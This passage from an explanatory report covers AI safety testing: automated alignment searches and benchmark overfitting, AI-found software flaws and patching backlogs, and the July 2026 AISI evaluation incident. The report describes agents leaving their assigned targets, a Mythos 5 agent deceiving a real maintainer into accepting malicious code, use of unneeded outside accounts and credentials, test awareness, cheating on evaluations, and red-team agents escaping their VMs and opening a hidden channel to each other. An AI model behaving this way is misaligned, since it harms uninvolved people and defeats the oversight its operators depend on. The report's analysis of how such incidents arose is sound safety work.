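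Anthropic doesn't consider even this a direct comparison, because the humans submitted plans they couldn't test and never saw a score, while the agents could correct their mistakes and try again. Some human ideas scored zero because they failed the check on general abilities, a problem the humans might have fixed after one trial run.

The side with more attempts also benefits more from luck. Suppose every method were equally good, and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 150 methods, about the number the agents had scored for each failure, would look about 13 points better than it really was. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would look about 5 points better. Chen and colleagues concede that taking the best of so many scores biases the agents' result upwards. They also say that researchers at the leading AI companies might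 have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

Two other findings suggest that ideas weren't the main difference. At their core, the best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same honest answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. And when Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from the human ideas, those searches did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The agents mostly used published methods too, and on sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one existing technique. The agents' contribution was a great deal of trial and error, at about $4 an hour.

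### What a good measure can do

All this suggests that for a familiar failure, someone with a good enough measure can find a fix fairly cheaply. The hard part is the measure, and one benchmark is not enough. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with only one benchmark counting towards the score:

| Benchmark that counted | Share of the gap closed on it | Effect on related benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
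| Open Prompt Injection | 71% | 12% worse on one, 2% better on another |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 69% | Close to none on average |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 24% | Close to none on average |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 79% | Close to none on average |

The agents had learned to do well on one test without making the model noticeably safer. These are respected benchmarks, and a developer who looked only at the middle column would have thought that at least three of the four searches had succeeded. Developers need several tests with different blind spots, and choosing them takes an evaluator's knowledge of how a failure shows up.

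The method also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri scores in the main study. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model show more signs of recognising the audit, but they would not have caught a model that recognised it without showing any signs.

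An automated search also works only on failures that someone has already noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to check. If agents do that research, it may contain systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or audits can measure.

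In 2026, Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and reported that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. An automated researcher could now try to improve a model's score on that exercise, which wasn't possible before the incidents because the test didn't exist.

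## Finding and repairing software flaws

Evaluators give models hacking exercises to find out how much the models could help an attacker. Sometimes a model finds an unreported flaw, and the test also helps defenders. In 2026, the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous abilities found a flaw in the Firefox browser while evaluating GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Firefox's developer, Mozilla, fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for working attacks on popular software. The fix prompted contestants to withdraw five of the six Firefox entries.

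In these cases, the AI system does the testing and the weakness is in ordinary software. Developers have been finding and fixing such weaknesses for decades, so there is much more evidence about whether this practice works for software than for jailbreaks.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a photo viewer uses the width written at the start of each image file without checking it. If the width is wrong, the viewer may write data to parts of memory it shouldn't, and an attacker may be able to use that to take over the computer.

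Attackers and defenders begin with the same work. If an image viewer has a flaw, for example, both have to find it, prove that it is real by making a file that triggers it, and judge how serious it is. The flaw is more serious if the viewer opens images from the web automatically than if it only opens files the user picks.

The attacker can stop there, but the defender still has to write a fix and check that ordinary photos still open. If some old cameras always recorded a photo's width slightly wrong, a strict fix would stop their owners from opening their pictures. The maintainer, who is responsible for the program, then has to accept the fix and publish it, and users have to install it.

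Skill at attacking software helps with the steps that attack and repair have in common, and with checking that the fix holds. It helps less with preserving the program's functions, and it doesn't help with getting people to install the update.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems searched 54 million lines of code from existing open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The scoring favoured systems that wrote good patches quickly. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* breaks down the patches for real flaws by programming language.

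| | Planted flaws | Real flaws in C programs | Real flaws in Java programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 of 63 | 6 | 12 |
| Patched | 43 of 63 | 0 | 11 |

Together, the teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. (Early reports gave 77% and 61% because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws.) These totals combine the results of seven systems, so any one system would probably find and patch fewer flaws.

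The real flaws are a better test, though there are only 18 of them. The systems patched planted flaws about equally well in both languages, but they patched none of the six real ones in C, one of which maintainers had already found and fixed. Six flaws are too few to show that AI systems are bad at repairing C programs, but success on planted flaws doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA also advertises a cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But according to its slides, a successful task could be a proof that a flaw was real, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that at least one team patched. That figure probably overstates the cost in practical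 use, because seven teams were paying to do the same work.

The contest also produced some evidence that finding a flaw helps with repairing it. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said that finding a flaw may help a system write a patch where other ways of generating code struggle. However, three of the 11 patches for real Java flaws came from systems that had not proved the flaw existed, so proof isn't always necessary. Patches ranged from one line to more than 300. The longest came from Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that finished second and now works with OpenAI to repair open-source software.

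### Project Glasswing

Anthropic concluded in early 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first. Anthropic (2026) announced this arrangement, Project Glasswing, in April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

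By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say how many of these the partners had fixed, except for Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

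Anthropic has published much more about its own search for flaws in open-source software, including a dashboard that it updates from time to time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the first figures for reports and patches. The dashboard itself has the latest figures (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
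|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled. Anthropic's totals grew by about 150 reports and about 23 patches a week.

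In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. The first was that most reports were recent, and maintainers by convention have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. This no longer explains the low number. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those reports would still have been unpatched over five months later, apart from any that turned out to be duplicates.

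The second was that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic misses some patches. This still happens, but Anthropic would have to miss a great many patches to change the overall conclusion. The third was that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from other people.

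Companies that repair their own code move faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. This suggests that open-source fixes are delayed more by people's limited time than by the difficulty of writing patches.

### How many of the flaws are real?

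Most of Claude's findings are only candidates. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" includes flaws somebody had already reported and ones the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The confirmation rate is therefore a good measure of whether the flaws Claude reports are real, but a worse measure of how many new and useful reports it produces.

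Most of the reports also skipped this review. The outside firms reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers had not yet heard from the firms about thousands of flaws the firms had confirmed, because the reports still had to be written or sent.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, thought there was "something fishy" about how few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This prevents Anthropic from changing a finding unnoticed, but outsiders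 can't judge whether the finding is any good until the details are released.

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. About five months into the project, he compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). He found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, although the dashboard listed 421. He also counted more findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates than findings with a fix. In November, Anthropic removed many more duplicates, which lowered its total number of reports below October's.

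Garrity also found that Claude exaggerates severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's own figures from May, reviewers agreed with the model's high or critical ratings only 62% of the time. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings do little to help an overloaded maintainer decide which report to read first.

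### OpenAI's human and automatic counts

OpenAI runs a similar effort called Daybreak. It includes Codex Security, a tool that scans code, looks for evidence that a flaw is real, proposes a patch and checks the result. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed.

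OpenAI's graphic shows the larger number. The smaller one is better evidence because a person looked at each finding, though that person may have accepted the tool's result without verifying it. OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic check works. If a second scan no longer reports a flaw, somebody may have repaired it or deleted that part of the program, or the scan may have missed it. Both numbers can also include minor flaws, so neither is comparable with Anthropic's 629.

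OpenAI pays people to do the work that overwhelms maintainers of open-source software. In Patch the Planet, which it founded with Trail of Bits, security engineers first ask maintainers what help they want. Before anyone reports a finding, the engineers reproduce it, check it against the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct its severity. They also write and test patches, which maintainers can accept or refuse. OpenAI says this human review is necessary because its models still produce many false positives.

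By late June, the engineers had worked on 19 projects and identified hundreds of security issues, and maintainers had accepted dozens of their patches. That is far fewer than Codex Security's half a million, but these are fixes that maintainers had accepted. The engineers also left projects with better ways to test their own code. In less than a day, they used a model to build a set of automated tests that feed a program strange inputs until it fails, which Trail of Bits estimates would normally take several weeks. Another of their tools searches elsewhere for flaws similar to old, published ones.

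### Does the supply run out?

Patching gives most of its protection once few flaws are left, and real programs may never reach that point.

In 2004, Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that there was little evidence that finding flaws had any benefit. If finding and fixing flaws left noticeably fewer of them, people should find fewer in a given version of a program as it gets older. He looked for this decline in a government database, using 1,391 flaws for his main analysis, and could barely detect it. Under the most favourable assumptions, half the flaws were still there after about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no decline at all.

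Publishing a flaw has a cost, because attackers learn about it and many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla compared that cost with the risk of keeping quiet. Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker later finds the flaw independently, $C_{\text{priv}}$ the damage done while only a few attackers know about it, and $C_{\text{pub}}$ the damage after everyone knows. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

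$$p\,(C_{\text{priv}}+C_{\text{pub}})>C_{\text{pub}}$$

For example, if the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, $p$ has to be more than two thirds. Rescorla thought $p$ was usually tiny. He added that even if attackers would find every flaw eventually, most people would rather suffer the damage later than now.

His argument covers only the routine publication of new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought that research into new kinds, or into finding flaws automatically, might well be worthwhile. He also recommended more effort to get patches installed quickly. Faster patching lowers $C_{\text{pub}}$ and makes publication more attractive.

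Two years later, Ozment and Schechter found a clearer decline in *Milk or Wine*. They thought Rescorla's database was unreliable about when flaws first appeared, so they traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers care a great deal about security. Of the flaws already present in a version from May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the next seven and a half years and 28 in the second half. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the total by the end of that period.

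This is good evidence that a determined team can reduce the supply of flaws, but it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old ones. In the 100-flaw example, an attacker who had found five flaws at random would still have an 86% chance of having at least one that works after 68 repairs. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, and reports would have fallen if people had lost interest. In 2026, OpenAI's models found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD's kernel, the core of the system, for 23 years.

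*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, but their new code was not necessarily better than their old code. A growing program can therefore gain new flaws even as fewer of its old ones remain.

A redesign can help with both problems. In November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 CVE records (entries in a public catalogue of flaws). About two thirds were for errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, like the error in the photo viewer. That share may be inflated because a memory error often crashes the program, which makes it easy to prove. Some programming languages prevent nearly all memory errors, and Anthropic suggests using models to rewrite old programs in them. But rewriting a program risks breaking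 it and requires even more work from the maintainer than a patch does.

### When two people find the same flaw

Rescorla assumed that finders choose flaws at random. The more their searches overlap, the higher $p$ is.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for flaws that more than one party had reported and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. Their first version, summarised in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept secret and reported in 2017 that someone else had about a 5.7% chance per year of finding the same flaw. Flashpoint quotes RAND's conclusion that such flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

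With $p$ at 12.7%, publishing is worthwhile under Rescorla's formula only if secret attacks do almost seven times as much damage as public ones. But the true value of $p$ is probably higher, because attackers don't report what they find, so these studies miss many of the rediscoveries that matter most.

AI tools could raise the overlap considerably. Two people who give the same model the same program are likely to get some of the same answers, and models from different companies may search in similar ways. OpenAI says Codex Security independently identified the patterns behind four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, fixed in 2026. At least two of those four are also on Anthropic's list. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Codex Security now in research preview*, listed 14 catalogued flaws, two of which somebody else had also reported. And if the Firefox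 patch did cause the withdrawals from Pwn2Own, several teams had been relying on the same flaw that GPT-5.5 found.

These are a few selected examples, so they don't establish a new rate. But if the overlap has risen, Rescorla's objection is weaker than it was in 2004. A defender who uses a strong model first could then remove many of the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would find, although an attacker with a better model would still find others.

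An unrepaired flaw is also more dangerous when different people are more likely to find the same flaws. If all 4,458 unpatched flaws reported by Anthropic are real and each has a 12.7% chance of rediscovery, other people would find about 570 of them. At 50%, they would find more than 2,200. Sometimes the other finder is friendly. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, but nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers have found.

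### Disclosure before repair

The 90-day convention is a compromise. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore a report forever, but publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look. People who find jailbreaks face the same choice. The deadline works reasonably well when a maintainer receives a few reports a year. When hundreds arrive at once, the deadline can pass before anyone has time to write a patch, and then publication mainly helps attackers.

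A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone can read a change to an open-source program, and an attacker may compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong before most users have updated. In 2004, Rescorla mentioned rumours that attackers did this even with closed software, where they have to reconstruct the change from the finished program. Anthropic says that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of turning a flaw into an attack. For this reason, finders who follow the convention usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details.

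Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, so the count doesn't show how many users are safe. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have fixed it, but each device remains at risk until it receives the new version.

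Defenders also have limited time before attackers get comparable tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. At their pace between May and November, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported.

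## The AI Security Institute's own test environment

In July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code submitted by an AI agent that AISI was testing. AISI had not asked the agent to submit it. AISI spends much of its time looking for weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards, so the incident is a good case for examining whether expert testers can secure their own systems.

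Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous, because the evaluator may switch off the model's safeguards and tell it to hack something. The evaluator normally runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it from affecting anything outside the test.

Evaluators also hold access that thieves would want. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, studied outside evaluators' access to new models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, RUSI found no common framework for granting or revoking that access and no standard way of managing credentials.

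### Three exercises before the incident

AISI had been working on the security of its tests since at least August 2025, when it released a toolkit for sandboxing agents. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to measure systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. The benchmark covers containers, a common type of sandbox in which separate programs share one operating system.

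In April, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite some initial countermeasures, it identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The agent could do all this without breaking out. AISI warned that an agent might include sensitive information in its requests to outside services, because of a prompt injection or through its own reasoning. The agent had also worked out that it was being tested, and such evaluation awareness can make test results less reliable.

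In early July, AISI's engineers described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, or settings that don't work as intended. AISI was applying an attacker's skills to its own systems, much as Mozilla had done with Firefox.

All three exercises dealt with weaknesses in the test environment. None of them covered the internet connection that AISI had opened on purpose, and agents caused trouble through it later that month.

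### The evaluation of late July

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with one it already had. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. Each agent had to break into the simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds.

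In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond those limits and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved outside accounts and services that it didn't need for the task.

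Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent, which left material online that later agents found and used. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. The sandboxes separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could still affect each other through public websites.

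None of the other five models went out of bounds, but this is weak evidence about any one of them because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 would still stay in bounds for nine independent runs about 12% of the time.

### Which conditions AISI intended

AISI had chosen the two most permissive conditions, and other parts of the set-up didn't work as it expected, so this was not a case of agents escaping from a sandbox.

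| Part of the set-up | What AISI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On, so that agents could download tools as an attacker would | Some agents also used it to target real people |
| The developers' cyber classifiers | Off, to measure the models' full abilities | As intended |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | Agents stay inside the sandbox | No agent tried to break out |
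| Targets | Only the simulated networks | Agents went further in 10 runs |
| The task | Agents can solve it within the rules | In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time and no longer is.

The evaluation began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The people running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

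The response was quick, but it came three days after the evaluation started. AISI's general security monitoring had triggered an alert because one agent sent its traffic through an anonymity network. An agent that used ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI worked with GitHub, where much of this happened, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had dealt with. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant because there was no reliable technical barrier. The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test, and open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

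### How much AISI already knew

AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people. It had not explicitly forbidden this because earlier experience had not made clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

But AISI knew enough to have had doubts. On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April, it had published work on when and why models act against their users' intentions. The new part seems to have been that an agent's unintended route to a solution could lead to strangers on the internet.

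The faulty prompt was a configuration error. An agent that sees no permitted way to finish a task has more reason to try a forbidden one. But the error can't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs agents went out of bounds with the right instructions.

A configuration mistake played a larger role at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular meant to keep its hacking exercises off the internet and told the models they had no access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Anthropic traced four incidents with its own models to the same kind of mistake at one evaluation partner. A search for misconfigurations, like the one AISI made in July, might have found Irregular's mistake. It would probably not have flagged the internet access in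 AISI's own tests, because AISI had allowed it on purpose.

AISI's monitoring failure is harder to excuse because it knew a lot about monitors that watch AI systems as they run, yet had none designed to do this for the evaluation. In December 2025 it published a study that tested attacks on monitoring systems for AI coding agents. On 23 July, two days before the evaluation, it published early lessons from red teaming the monitors that AI companies use internally. Anthropic said afterwards that its own internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

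The failure of priorities was probably the most important. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and its guidelines recommended fitting the sandbox to the evaluation. It had accepted the risk of open internet access in cyber tests of earlier models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If the cyber tests had used fine-grained network controls too, the faulty prompt and the lack of a dedicated monitor would have mattered much less.

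This sort of judgement is easy to get wrong when there are many runs. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000 and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 11% over 122 runs and more than 99% over 5,000. An evaluator that tests models all year can therefore expect to see behaviour whose chance in any one run looks negligible. New models can also make such behaviour more common even if the rest of the test stays the same.

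### The repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that, with support from the NCSC, it had made the three changes it promised in August.

One change was tighter control of internet access, which AISI had said it would have to justify each time instead of allowing by default. Another was real-time monitoring of evaluations that can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments. It now wants to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what the model could do if that happens. In August, it had also promised extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

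AISI called this the first phase of the work and resumed most of its evaluations. In August it had also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and intended to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the incident independently. The audit is important because AISI had no dedicated monitor for its earlier cyber evaluations either, so it could have missed other incidents.

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because some risks now appear while a model is still in development. AISI's own July evaluation is a good example of a practice that fell behind. AISI offers to help the industry work out better practices, which might later inform formal standards, but it doesn't seek to impose requirements.

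The British government announced related plans the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI and the NCSC will help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Ministers also plan to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, which would presumably include AISI's incident.

### Did Mythos 5 think the people were real?

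Mythos 5's behaviour might have an innocent explanation if the model believed that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. AISI published its analysis of that possibility on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team included Xander Davies, whose group tests companies' safeguards, and Robert Kirk, who had worked on safeguards for open-weight models.

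They recreated the evaluation as a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far. Then they either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

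AISI also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. According to The Indian Express, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5's mistakes were also all in one direction. It never gave a faulty argument that its targets were real, which a model that was merely confused should sometimes do.

These experiments are hard to interpret because the targets really were simulated, so Mythos 5's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. The cases where it called the attack harmful and carried it out anyway are better evidence of a fault in the model, because its actions contradicted its own answer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That advice seems right, because real people were involved in July.

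In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is good evidence that the choice of model mattered a great deal once an agent had reached that point, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would reach it.

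AISI failed to forbid such attacks, but a ban in the prompt might not have stopped Mythos 5 if telling it that its target was a real person made no difference. An explicit ban might have worked better than that information, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on one. AISI (2026) itself concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### How much exposure a test needs

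AISI can fairly reply to its critics that real attackers have the internet, so a test without internet access could make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI has also found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured abilities, so it has reason to worry about artificial limits.

AISI also discovered the problem itself and published an account one week later, after notifying GitHub. AISI has no model to sell and was admitting to a serious lapse, so it would be odd to suspect it of a publicity stunt, though Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were meant to show off the developers' new tools. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies".

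However, the need for realism doesn't justify access as broad as AISI allowed. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, which didn't require contacting strangers. A connection restricted to approved sites, or a stored copy of the tools, would have been enough for that, though either might have left out something a resourceful attacker would have found.

OpenAI has since gone further by deciding, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also considers live access unnecessary for most evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, its agents now use stored web pages instead. When OpenAI had other agents red-team the new arrangement, they found flaws that let them escape from their virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to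 contain them, and a hidden way to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and added checks for agents that try to collaborate. Cutting off the internet removes the danger that AISI had accepted, but somebody still has to attack the sandbox to find out whether it contains the agents.

AISI's later work shows why it wants to keep its tests realistic. In December 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had no planted attack route. In response, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

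This new range also had a configuration fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router set up incorrectly let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test was easier than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the fault along with the results. It had built the range with a specialist security company, and the NCSC had helped review the security design.

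## Testers who also build, and the rules on audit independence

AISI wrote the account of its own July incident and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. An outside review makes sense because people are poor judges of their own work. An evaluator who helps design a safeguard and later tests it has the same problem. In the house example, the friend who recommended a lock comes back to check whether a thief could open it. He would rather not find out that his advice was bad. He also recommended the lock because he couldn't think of a way to open it, so he may not think of one now.

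Two of the earlier cases clearly show this problem. NNSA staff wrote the warning signs on which Anthropic's nuclear classifier was based, then checked how well the classifier worked. Apollo Research built training tasks meant to make OpenAI's models more honest and also led the evaluations of whether the training had worked.

### How accountants handle it

The international code of ethics for accountants calls this a self-review threat, the danger that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made" by that accountant or by a colleague in the same firm. If a firm values a client's factory and then audits the accounts that contain the valuation, it has to check its own figure. For smaller clients, the code lets the firm reduce the threat, for instance by having different people do the valuation and the audit. For listed companies and others in which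 the public has a large stake, the code bars the firm from providing any service that might create the threat.

American law has a similar ban. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Section 201 of the Act bars an auditor from selling certain services to a listed company while auditing it, including "financial information systems design and implementation". Without this ban, an auditor that had built the software for recording a client's sales would have to certify that the software recorded them correctly.

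Auditors can still tell a client that its controls are weak, and they must report the serious weaknesses they find, but they may not design the replacement controls. By that standard, CAISI acted like an auditor when it reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent and left the repair to OpenAI. The NNSA and Apollo both did work that the rule would forbid an auditor to do. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is harder to classify, because OpenAI doesn't say how often AISI suggested specific repairs.

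### Where the comparison breaks down

Competent accountants who audit the same books should reach roughly the same conclusion because they apply the same standards, but AI evaluators have few standards to apply. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts do, and proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was.

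Without standards, the quality of a test depends heavily on the tester's skill. An evaluator who is bad at jailbreaking will miss jailbreaks, and the resulting report will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A strict independence rule could therefore make testing worse if it excluded the best attackers for having done advisory work and left the job to less skilled testers.

The nuclear classifier is the extreme example, because only people with the right security clearance can judge whether its labels are correct. A rule like Sarbanes-Oxley's might have left it with no competent tester. But the NNSA oversees several weapons laboratories, and scientists at one of them who had not helped write the indicators could probably have tested the classifier.

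Financial audits and safeguard tests also differ in timing. An auditor gives an opinion on accounts for a year that has ended, whereas a developer may change a safeguard several times in the weeks around a release. An independent assessment of one version is therefore weaker evidence about later versions.

### The case for closeness

The people who find a failure often understand it best, and they can help fix it sooner if they talk regularly with the engineers. OpenAI's work with AISI and CAISI is the best example.

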